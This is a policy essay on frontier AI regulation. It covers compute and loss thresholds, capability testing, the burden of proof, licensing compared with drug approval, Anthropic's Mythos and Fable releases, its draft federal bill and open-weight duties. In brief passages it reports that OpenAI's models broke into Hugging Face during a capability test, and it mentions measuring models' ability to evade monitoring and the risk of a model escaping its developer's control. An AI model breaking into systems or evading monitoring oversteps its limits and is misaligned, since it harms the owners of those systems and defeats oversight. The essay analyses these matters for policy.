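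A reporting law like this applies two filters, the compute threshold and the definition of an incident. If the threshold covers 90% of dangerous models and the definition covers half of their warning signs, the state will hear about only 45% of those signs. Covering 95% of dangerous models would raise this to 47.5%, while covering 90% of the warning signs would raise it to 81%.

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed. The resulting recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies. Standards that apply regardless of size would cover dangerous models that are small, but they would also burden the developers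 of thousands of harmless ones. That burden would depend on how much the standards required of a company with three employees.

### The same capability for less compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that more efficient algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. The next table applies that rate, and a rate half as fast, to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

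| Years later | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The compute needed for a capability that first appears exactly at the American threshold of 10^26 could fall below that threshold almost immediately. It would fall below the European threshold of 10^25 15 months later at the faster rate, or 25 months later at the slower rate. The European threshold therefore covers any given capability for one or two years longer.

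Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up. After four years at the faster rate, the threshold would be about 7.7 × 10^22 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model of that size would cost about $107,000, compared with about $139 million for 10^26. A law that at first covered only a handful of giant companies would by then extend to university laboratories.

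The sixfold figure may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a start-up with enough compute might still not know how to use it as efficiently as they do.

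The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, and whether the threshold should fall with it depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a certain level of skill in biology lets an amateur make a pathogen, that skill is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to reach, and a fixed threshold misses more harm every year. But in computer security, defenders can use last year's best model to repair the flaws it can find. Last year's capability may then be less dangerous, and lowering the threshold to cover it would mostly produce false alarms.

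### How many models will be covered

The compute needed for a given capability is falling, but developers keep training larger models, so more of them exceed any fixed threshold. The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the definitions every year, but its reports begin in 2027, and the legislature would still have to act on them.

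*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models. If compliance cost $1 million per model, covering a hundred more models would cost $100 million. But the number of developers matters more to competition than the number of models, because a company that trains 20 of them can reuse most of its compliance work.

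They also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep false alarms low. But dangerous models would escape it sooner than they would escape a fixed threshold, because it rises as the largest run grows. If the largest run grew fourfold in a year while the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold, a model as capable as one exactly at the threshold could be trained a year later with 1/24 of the compute set by the new threshold.

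### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would cover developers of models above 10^25 FLOP if they also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the same conditions. Covered developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and submit to outside evaluation.

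In October, a bill that David Sacks described as written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post, which Sacks opens by asking whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier.

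Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Dario Amodei called for a federal law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he placed the leading models near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that the rules would burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer companies could absorb the cost.

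This objection is mostly mistaken when applied to the June framework. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would exceed the compute threshold but still be exempt. An independent developer would be far from meeting either financial condition. The framework also adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, so rising prices alone would not bring in more firms.

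But Sacks wrote "eventually", and some growing companies would be covered in time. A start-up with no sales could be covered immediately if investors gave it $1.2 billion a year to spend on research, but it could then easily afford a safety report.

The objection would be stronger if the law counted inherited compute. Suppose a software company with $600 million in AI revenue takes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and adapts it with another 10^22. The company is a thousand times below the threshold if only its own compute counts, but above it if the original training counts too. The second method would also cover every other company of that size that adapts such a model. Anthropic did not specify in the framework which count it intended. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original training, whereas the EU's one-third rule exempts companies that make small modifications. A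 federal law would need a rule like the EU's to avoid many false alarms.

Both sides have interests at stake, since Sacks's profession depends on start-ups and Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. The financial conditions are evidence against the theory that Anthropic wanted to crush small rivals, but it could still gain an advantage over medium-sized ones.

### The December disclosure

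On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan added that many used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the figure includes the training that follows the first, most compute-intensive stage.

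Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model. It said only "most", so its largest models may have used more than 10^26, and its statement covers only Claude. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that recent models from OpenAI and xAI had probably exceeded 10^26, and it expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Sacks's 10^27 could still be right for some companies' largest models, but it does not describe the frontier as a whole well.

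How long a 10^25 FLOP model stays behind depends on how much compute the leading models used. If they used 10^27 FLOP, and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with 10^25 could match today's leaders in about 31 months. If they used only 5 × 10^25, this would take about 11 months, and a law that exempted everything below 10^26 would exempt the leading models too.

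SB 53 may already miss capable models trained with less compute. Anthropic is a frontier developer under the law if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it must report on new models and report incidents only for models above that threshold. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from both requirements, however capable it was. Anthropic publishes similar reports voluntarily, so the public may have lost little so far. It would lose more if a less forthcoming developer learned to build equally capable models with the same compute.

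The disclosure supports Anthropic's side of the argument, but outsiders can't check it without figures for each model. It also shows that some duties don't apply to Anthropic's own models, though the company might have preferred people to think they did. Europe's 10^25 threshold probably covers many of the same models, so a matching American threshold would add less work for Anthropic than for a developer that doesn't sell in Europe.

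Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but now thinks some of them used less than 10^26. Nesov believes the newer Mythos and Fable models could still have used more. backslashN also worries that international agreements that monitor large computing clusters would miss anyone who can build a dangerous model on a small one.

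Part of the uncertainty comes from measuring compute in FLOP, because the laws count 16-bit and 8-bit operations equally even though chips do 8-bit operations faster. Nesov notes that older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. A company that used the same Rubin chips for the same number of days could therefore report 5 × 10^25 FLOP using 16-bit numbers, which is below the American threshold, or 2.2 × 10^26 using 8-bit numbers, which is above it. There would be little difference in what the model could do.

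### Revenue and spending

Legislators use revenue to decide which companies can afford to comply, not to measure danger. Exempting companies with low revenue protects new entrants from false alarms but leaves the public exposed to harms the rule misses among those entrants. In the opening example, the lower threshold covered 800 extra models and cost $800 million for each disaster it could prevent. Suppose a revenue condition exempted 700 of those models. The total cost would fall to $100 million, but if the dangerous model was equally likely to be any of the 800, the chance of covering it would fall to one in eight, so the cost per disaster prevented would still be $800 million.

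The exemption therefore improves the trade-off only if small firms' models are less dangerous than large firms' models, or if the duties hurt small firms by more than the $1 million they spend. The duties often do hurt small firms by more than that, but it is doubtful that their models are less dangerous than large firms' models above the same compute threshold.

A sliding scale avoids an all-or-nothing exemption. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a federal proposal with two levels for frontier developers, one for yearly revenue above $50 million and another for revenue above $500 million.

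For a laboratory that has yet to sell anything, spending is a better guide to size than revenue. Michigan's proposed House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any developer that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But a threshold in dollars becomes outdated even faster than one in FLOP. If compute becomes 30% cheaper each year and the amount needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that cost $100 million would cost about $12 million after one year and $1.4 million after two.

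### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach is to test models for dangerous capabilities. A rule based on a perfect test would exempt a huge weather model and cover a small model that could design a pathogen. Anthropic accepts in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

Without a compute threshold, someone has to test every model to find out which ones the law covers. At $10,000 each, testing all 100,000 models in the opening example would cost $1 billion, while testing only the 1,000 above the lower compute threshold would cost $10 million. The extra $990 million would find one additional dangerous model. Small developers would pay most of that money to prove that the law doesn't apply to them. With compute as a first filter, the developers of the largest models pay for the testing.

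Tests of the model itself can also be wrong. A developer that tests its own model has a reason not to try very hard to make it misbehave, which leads to missed harms. Tests can also raise false alarms, because a model can answer exam questions about viruses without being useful to someone in a laboratory.

Another weakness of capability tests is that they can't trigger duties before training starts, yet thieves can steal a model before its release and its developer can use it internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their capabilities. A compute threshold can require security measures from the first day of training, but it also imposes them on models that turn out to be harmless.

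### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a better model.

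Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, so a loss threshold gives no exemption to a company that achieves the same result with a sixth of the compute. But loss doesn't capture what the model learns later through reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan answered Pachocki with figures reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. In the table, better models have a higher score on the capability index, AECI. The last column shows what would happen under a hypothetical rule that restricted models with a loss below 0.89, if danger actually began at an index of 140.

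| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Result of the invented rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | Correct permission |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | Missed harm |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | Missed harm |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | False alarm |

The rule misclassifies three of the four models, and moving the limit wouldn't fix this, because any limit loose enough to allow GPT-4.5 would also allow o1 and o3, which are more capable. The rule has the same weakness with Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Compute thresholds that count reinforcement learning, as SB 53's does, at least reflect the additional training.

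These examples favour Kaplan's argument because they compare models that differ mainly in what happened after pretraining. Pachocki also wanted to combine loss with other measurements. A limit based on several measures would catch o3 if one of them was a capability score.

Kaplan has two further objections to a limit on loss. Developers can change their loss by changing the training mix or the evaluation format, and each laboratory measures it with its own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not numbers. A limit would also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. If it is, the rule would increase the risk it was meant to control, and the public would bear most of that risk.

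Anthropic prefers a set of measures that includes a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The number of errors depends on how a regulator combines the measures. If exceeding any one limit triggers the duties, each new measure reduces missed harms and adds false alarms. Three independent measures that each flag 5% of harmless models would together flag about 14% of them. If a model has to exceed all three limits, the rule would cover almost no harmless models, but three measures that each catch 80% of dangerous models would together catch only 51%.

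## Licences, release approval and the burden of proof

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. The law must also determine what happens to a covered model while nobody knows whether it is dangerous, and that depends on who bears the burden of proof.

Suppose developers finish 100 frontier models, five of them dangerous. Early tests clear 60 of the harmless ones and expose two of the dangerous ones. The other 38, three of them dangerous, stay in doubt for three months. Suppose also that waiting costs developers and their customers $5 million for each harmless model, and that each dangerous model on sale does $200 million of damage to the public before better evidence arrives. If developers must prove safety, all 38 wait, and developers and their customers lose $175 million on the 35 harmless ones. If the government must prove danger, all 38 go on sale, and the public loses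 $600 million from the three dangerous ones.

The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the burden of proof determines who bears the cost of gaps in that evidence. Putting the burden on developers isn't always cheaper. If each dangerous model caused $50 million of damage, the public would lose $150 million, which is less than the cost of making everyone wait.

### Four designs, from strict to light

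| Design | Who must prove what | While the evidence is unclear | Who pays in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | The developer, that it can handle a model that does not exist yet | Training does not start | The developer and its future customers |
| Approval before release | The developer, that the finished model is safe enough | The model waits | The developer and its waiting customers |
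| Release unless the government objects | The government, that there is a reason to stop the model before a deadline | The model waits until the deadline, then goes on sale | The developer briefly, then the public |
| Penalties afterwards | Victims or the government, that the model did the damage | The model is on sale | The public |

A licence to train requires proof of safety before there is a model to test, so the regulator has to judge the developer instead. An incumbent can show how it handled its earlier models, but an entrant may have no such record. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $480,000 a day, so a start-up that had to keep them idle for a month while it waited for a licence would lose $14.4 million. However, the licence can protect the public during training and testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

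An approval rule gives the regulator a finished model to test, but by then the developer has already paid to build it. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month for eight months, until rivals overtook it. A three-month review would cost the developer $300 million, unless rivals' models faced the same delay.

A shortage of government reviewers causes false alarms if the law requires approval before a model goes on sale, and missed harms if the model may go on sale unless the government objects by a deadline. Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency can review two. An approval rule would add one model a month to the queue, most of them harmless, while a deadline would let one model a month reach the public unreviewed.

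Penalties afterwards cost developers nothing while the danger is uncertain, and the victims may never recover their losses.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI efforts and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself, and asked the senators not to burden small companies and open-source developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, proposed a safety review, like the one for drugs, before any wide release.

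Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Licensing a company and approving each of its models are different procedures, but both put the burden of proof on the developer, so he had changed his position.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. People harmed by a model could also sue. The framework was a short outline that set no standard of proof and no time limit for a decision, which would determine much of how burdensome a licence would be.

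*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its fullest treatment. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and compared ways of enforcing the standards: self-regulation, a supervisor with power to punish, and licences to deploy or develop frontier models. It also warned that such rules could slow innovation and protect the leading companies from competition, and proposed confining them to a small class of models. The warning is more credible because several of the paper's 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could have gained from weaker competition.

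### What happened when the burden moved for drugs

Drug approval is the best-measured case, partly because the United States moved from one of these designs to another. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that it was unsafe. The agency could extend the period to 180 days. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

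Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, prompted the change. Few of the children were American, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. So the lighter rule did stop the drug, but only because Kelsey persisted.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the effects of the 1962 drug law. Companies introduced more than 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman attributed nearly all of this decline to the law and found little sign that it had reduced the proportion of new drugs that were ineffective. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

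That is strong evidence that moving the burden of proof can cause large losses, but the size of the effect is doubtful, because the number of new drugs had already peaked before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which did not have the same requirement to prove that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs for each dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American companies would otherwise have matched the British decline, the law halved their output per dollar, which is a large loss but much smaller than the sixfold fall suggests.

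The usual standard for drug approval accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In the later version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated the harm from approving useless drugs and from rejecting effective ones for 25 deadly diseases, then looked for the standard that minimized the total. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best standard accepted a chance of about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%. Under the best standard for pancreatic cancer, regulators would approve at least 240 of every 1,000 useless drugs instead of 25, but patients would still gain on balance because regulators would also approve more of the drugs that work.

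A regulator that applies a single standard to every disease is therefore too strict for some and too lenient for others, and the same would be true of a single standard for every AI product.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Isakov and colleagues could vary the standard because each drug treats a known disease. The same frontier model drafts letters and answers questions about viruses, so a regulator would have to set one standard for both uses or separate rules for each. The FDA can also estimate how often drugs fail from decades of trials, while AI regulators have no comparable base rate.

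Drugs and AI systems also differ in who bears the harm. A dying patient may reasonably choose a drug that might not work, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack did not choose to take the risk.

Unlike a drug, which harms nobody until someone takes it, a model can do damage before it goes on sale, when release approval would come too late. On the other hand, much of the cost of the 1962 law came from the requirement to prove that drugs worked. The AI proposals would require developers to show only that a model is safe enough, so Peltzman's figures probably overstate the proposals' cost.

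Amodei wants regulators to be quicker with drugs and stricter with AI models. In the essay Anthropic published in June 2026, he complains that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation, partly because regulators assume most candidates fail. He fears that AI will produce more good drugs than this system can handle. For frontier models he favours rules like those for aviation, where aircraft must pass technical tests and the regulator can ground them. The two positions are compatible if, as he expects, AI makes drugs safer while the models themselves grow more dangerous. However, faster drug approval would also benefit Anthropic, which sells AI to drug makers.

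### Mythos Preview: the developer as its own regulator

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, though no law required it to. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so the company gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to find flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their model of test releases, people often thought it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about its risks.

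That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. So the precaution addressed a real hazard, though perhaps a narrower one than the publicity implied. If the model was mainly better at exploiting flaws, part of the danger came from known flaws that people hadn't repaired. Companies could use the delay to install overdue updates, whether or not they had access to Mythos.

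The selected organizations gained most, because they could search their systems before attackers had a similar tool. So did the people who used their software, to a lesser degree. A small software company outside the programme got no access, and if the trend held, attackers would have a similar tool about seven months later. Anthropic gave up sales, though it may have won some goodwill from the organizations it chose.

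How much the delay protected people depends on how many flaws were fixed. The security firm VulnCheck, in a critical review that *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November 2026, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% of the flaws had been fixed. A longer delay would have helped only if the maintainers could have used the extra time to fix more of them.

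On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so false alarms now affected individual requests instead of whole companies. Suppose users send a million requests about computer security, 100 of them malicious, and the filter diverts 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the rest. It would divert 95 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. If each harmless diversion wasted ten minutes, users would lose about 3,300 hours, worth about $200,000 at $60 an hour. The filter would then be worth having if each malicious request it diverted would otherwise have done more than about $2,100 of damage.

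That seems a small burden for protection against serious attacks, but it falls mostly on people who study or defend against them. Students of computer security, volunteers who maintain free software and companies under attack often trigger the filter. For example, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its own breach. Diversion is milder than refusal because the user still gets an answer. A developer could exempt defenders whose identity it has checked, but established defenders would qualify most easily.

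### What US agencies did in mid-2026

Google, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would review the models.

The Miami Herald reports that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model and the related Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) describes the order as covering US citizens, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, like the Miami Herald, says it concerned foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls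 the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Customers began to regain access the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

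The government stopped a release immediately and examined the evidence afterwards. Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the uncertainty for a little under three weeks. The customers lost less than they would have if the government had stopped the release a year later, because nobody had relied on Fable 5 for more than three days.

Without the evidence behind the order, outsiders can't tell whether it was a false alarm. Amodei reportedly called the government's cybersecurity concern vague and blamed a misunderstanding, while still holding that the government should have the power to restrict dangerous models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that account. The department may have lifted the order because the concern was mistaken, or because Anthropic dealt with it while the two worked together.

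The dispute did cause harm beyond the two models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who generally favours stricter AI rules, argues that the improvised order permanently damaged relations with American allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. Mowshowitz would prefer a formal power to stop a model first and argue the case afterwards, with a quick challenge in court.

### Anthropic's draft: the government must persuade a judge

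Anthropic, by contrast, proposed that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Politico published the confidential draft bill on 16 October, when the company had already been showing it to members of Congress.

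The procedure had several steps:

1. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers and their models. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
3. The department would petition a federal court in Washington, D.C., and make its own case.
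4. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public.

No other agency could suspend a model. Until the judge ruled, the developer could keep selling it, so the public would bear the risk.

The size limit does not follow expected cost. A model with a 90% chance of doing $900 million of damage has an expected cost of $810 million, but the department could not block it on those grounds. A model with a 1% chance of doing $2 billion of damage has an expected cost of $20 million, but the department might be able to block it if the judge accepted 1% as an imminent risk. The known damage from the Hugging Face breach falls far below either limit. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarks that $999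 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. The limits come from existing California law, where they mostly determine what developers must plan for and report, but a high limit does more harm when it restricts the power to block a model.

### Too weak

Most of the criticism came from people who wanted more safety. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The Act would require evaluators to meet standards. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Drug companies also pay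 for their own trials, but the FDA decides what a trial has to show.

This weakness makes the department's burden of proof harder to meet than it appears. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, while the department would depend largely on an evaluator the developer had chosen. A party that must prove its case without controlling the evidence will often lose even when it is right. Mowshowitz makes much the same point.

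Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. The judge would still hear about the second harm, since the department must show a risk of $1 billion or 50 casualties to get that far. But because the draft names only the first harm, a judge may give it extra weight. Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

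A month before the leak, 20 organizations had written to the Senate asking, at a minimum, for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The draft had compulsory evaluations but fell short on the other two.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial, and that courts should apply a standard meaningful enough to guard against abuse but not so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the draft with the emergency rules for workplace safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without notifying the employer, which is much closer to halting the activity first and hearing objections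 afterward.

The workplace rule is a useful compromise because an order issued without notice can last only five days. Suppose that stopping a harmless model costs its developer and customers $10 million a day, and that stopping a harmful one would prevent $1 billion in harm. By the usual formula, a five-day stop is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds about 5%, and a 90-day stop if it exceeds about 47%. The government could therefore stop a model briefly on weak evidence, as long as it needed much stronger evidence to extend the stop. That would protect the public during the first days without leaving the developer under an order that the government never has to justify.

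Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved after June, and any developer with a harmless model would have the same reason. But Cimino also said that the bill would not replace export controls. If he is right, the bill might not have prevented the June order, and it would protect developers less than its critics assume.

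### Too strict

Advocates of deregulation have mostly criticized which developers the draft covers, as in Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A better objection to the procedure is that every covered developer would pay for evaluations, even though the government would almost never block a model. If 20 models a year each needed a $2 million evaluation, the system would cost $40 million a year. To justify that cost, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by four percentage points, which is a lot to expect from evaluators who certify themselves. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.04 percentage points would be enough.

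The objection is therefore strong against evaluations that target the less severe harms the draft covers, but weak against those that target the most severe. It also gets stronger as evaluations become less reliable, so critics who find the draft too strict and those who find it too weak both have reason to want competent evaluators.

### Amodei's later statements

The draft was already milder than Amodei's June proposal that the government should block or reverse releases that did not meet high safety standards. It is much easier to prove that a model fails a standard than that a catastrophe is imminent. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which models improve. Cimino said after the leak that some of these ideas were too new to put into a bill, and promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws.

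On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) describes how they would work in practice. Agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could stop a training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Parekh calls the result close to a licence to train, because an agency could act even without an imminent risk.

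The comparison isn't exact, because these are principles and the October text was a bill, but Amodei had moved from nearly the lightest way of blocking a model to nearly the strictest. This shift weakens the theory that Anthropic only wanted to protect itself from the government. It fits the capture argument somewhat better, because Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators and would find that duty easier than a newcomer would.

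Amodei's principles met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei from the other direction, objecting that he asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Amodei now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous level of capability without matching safeguards, and this part of the plan would divide the burden of proof. Testers could first have to show that a model is that capable, and only then would the developer have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Developers of less capable models would pay only for a test. Developers of the most capable models would bear the uncertainty, possibly for a long time, because showing that a rare failure won't happen takes far more evidence than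 a few hundred test prompts without a failure.

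## What each error costs open-weight developers and their users

It is much harder to prove that a model's safeguards are good enough when anyone can download the model and remove them. An open-weight developer may also have no revenue from the model to pay for meeting the law's other requirements.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to the same few properties. Users benefit from being able to adapt a model and run it privately, but this freedom also means that common safety duties affect open-weight developers differently.

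| Duty | Developer that hosts its model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Tests the model with its safeguards | Must also consider versions without safeguards |
| Shut the model down | Switches off its servers | Can switch off only its own copies |
| Monitor use | Checks its logs | Sees nothing unless a hosting company cooperates |
| Enforce terms of use | Closes the user's account | Can end the licence but not delete the copy |
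| Answer for modified versions | Decides which modifications to allow | May not know that a version exists |

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) argues that safety proposals too often assume that a single company builds a product and controls what happens to it afterwards.

### Shutdown and derivatives in SB 1047

In June 2024, California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" without specifying whose copy. It mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives, which included modified versions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), assured open-source developers that the shutdown duty applied only to models they controlled, but the bill's wording did not clearly support this. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had promised to clarify it, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.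 The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), limited shutdown to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

Developers would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives they didn't control from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. They could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause such harm. Their testing plans would have had to consider people removing the safeguards. In practice, an open-weight model would have needed to be acceptably safe without any safeguards.

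Amendments in August 2024 narrowed this responsibility. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and that the original developer would answer only for harm its model had caused or "materially enabled". If a criminal could have built the dangerous version just as easily from scratch, the developer would not be responsible.

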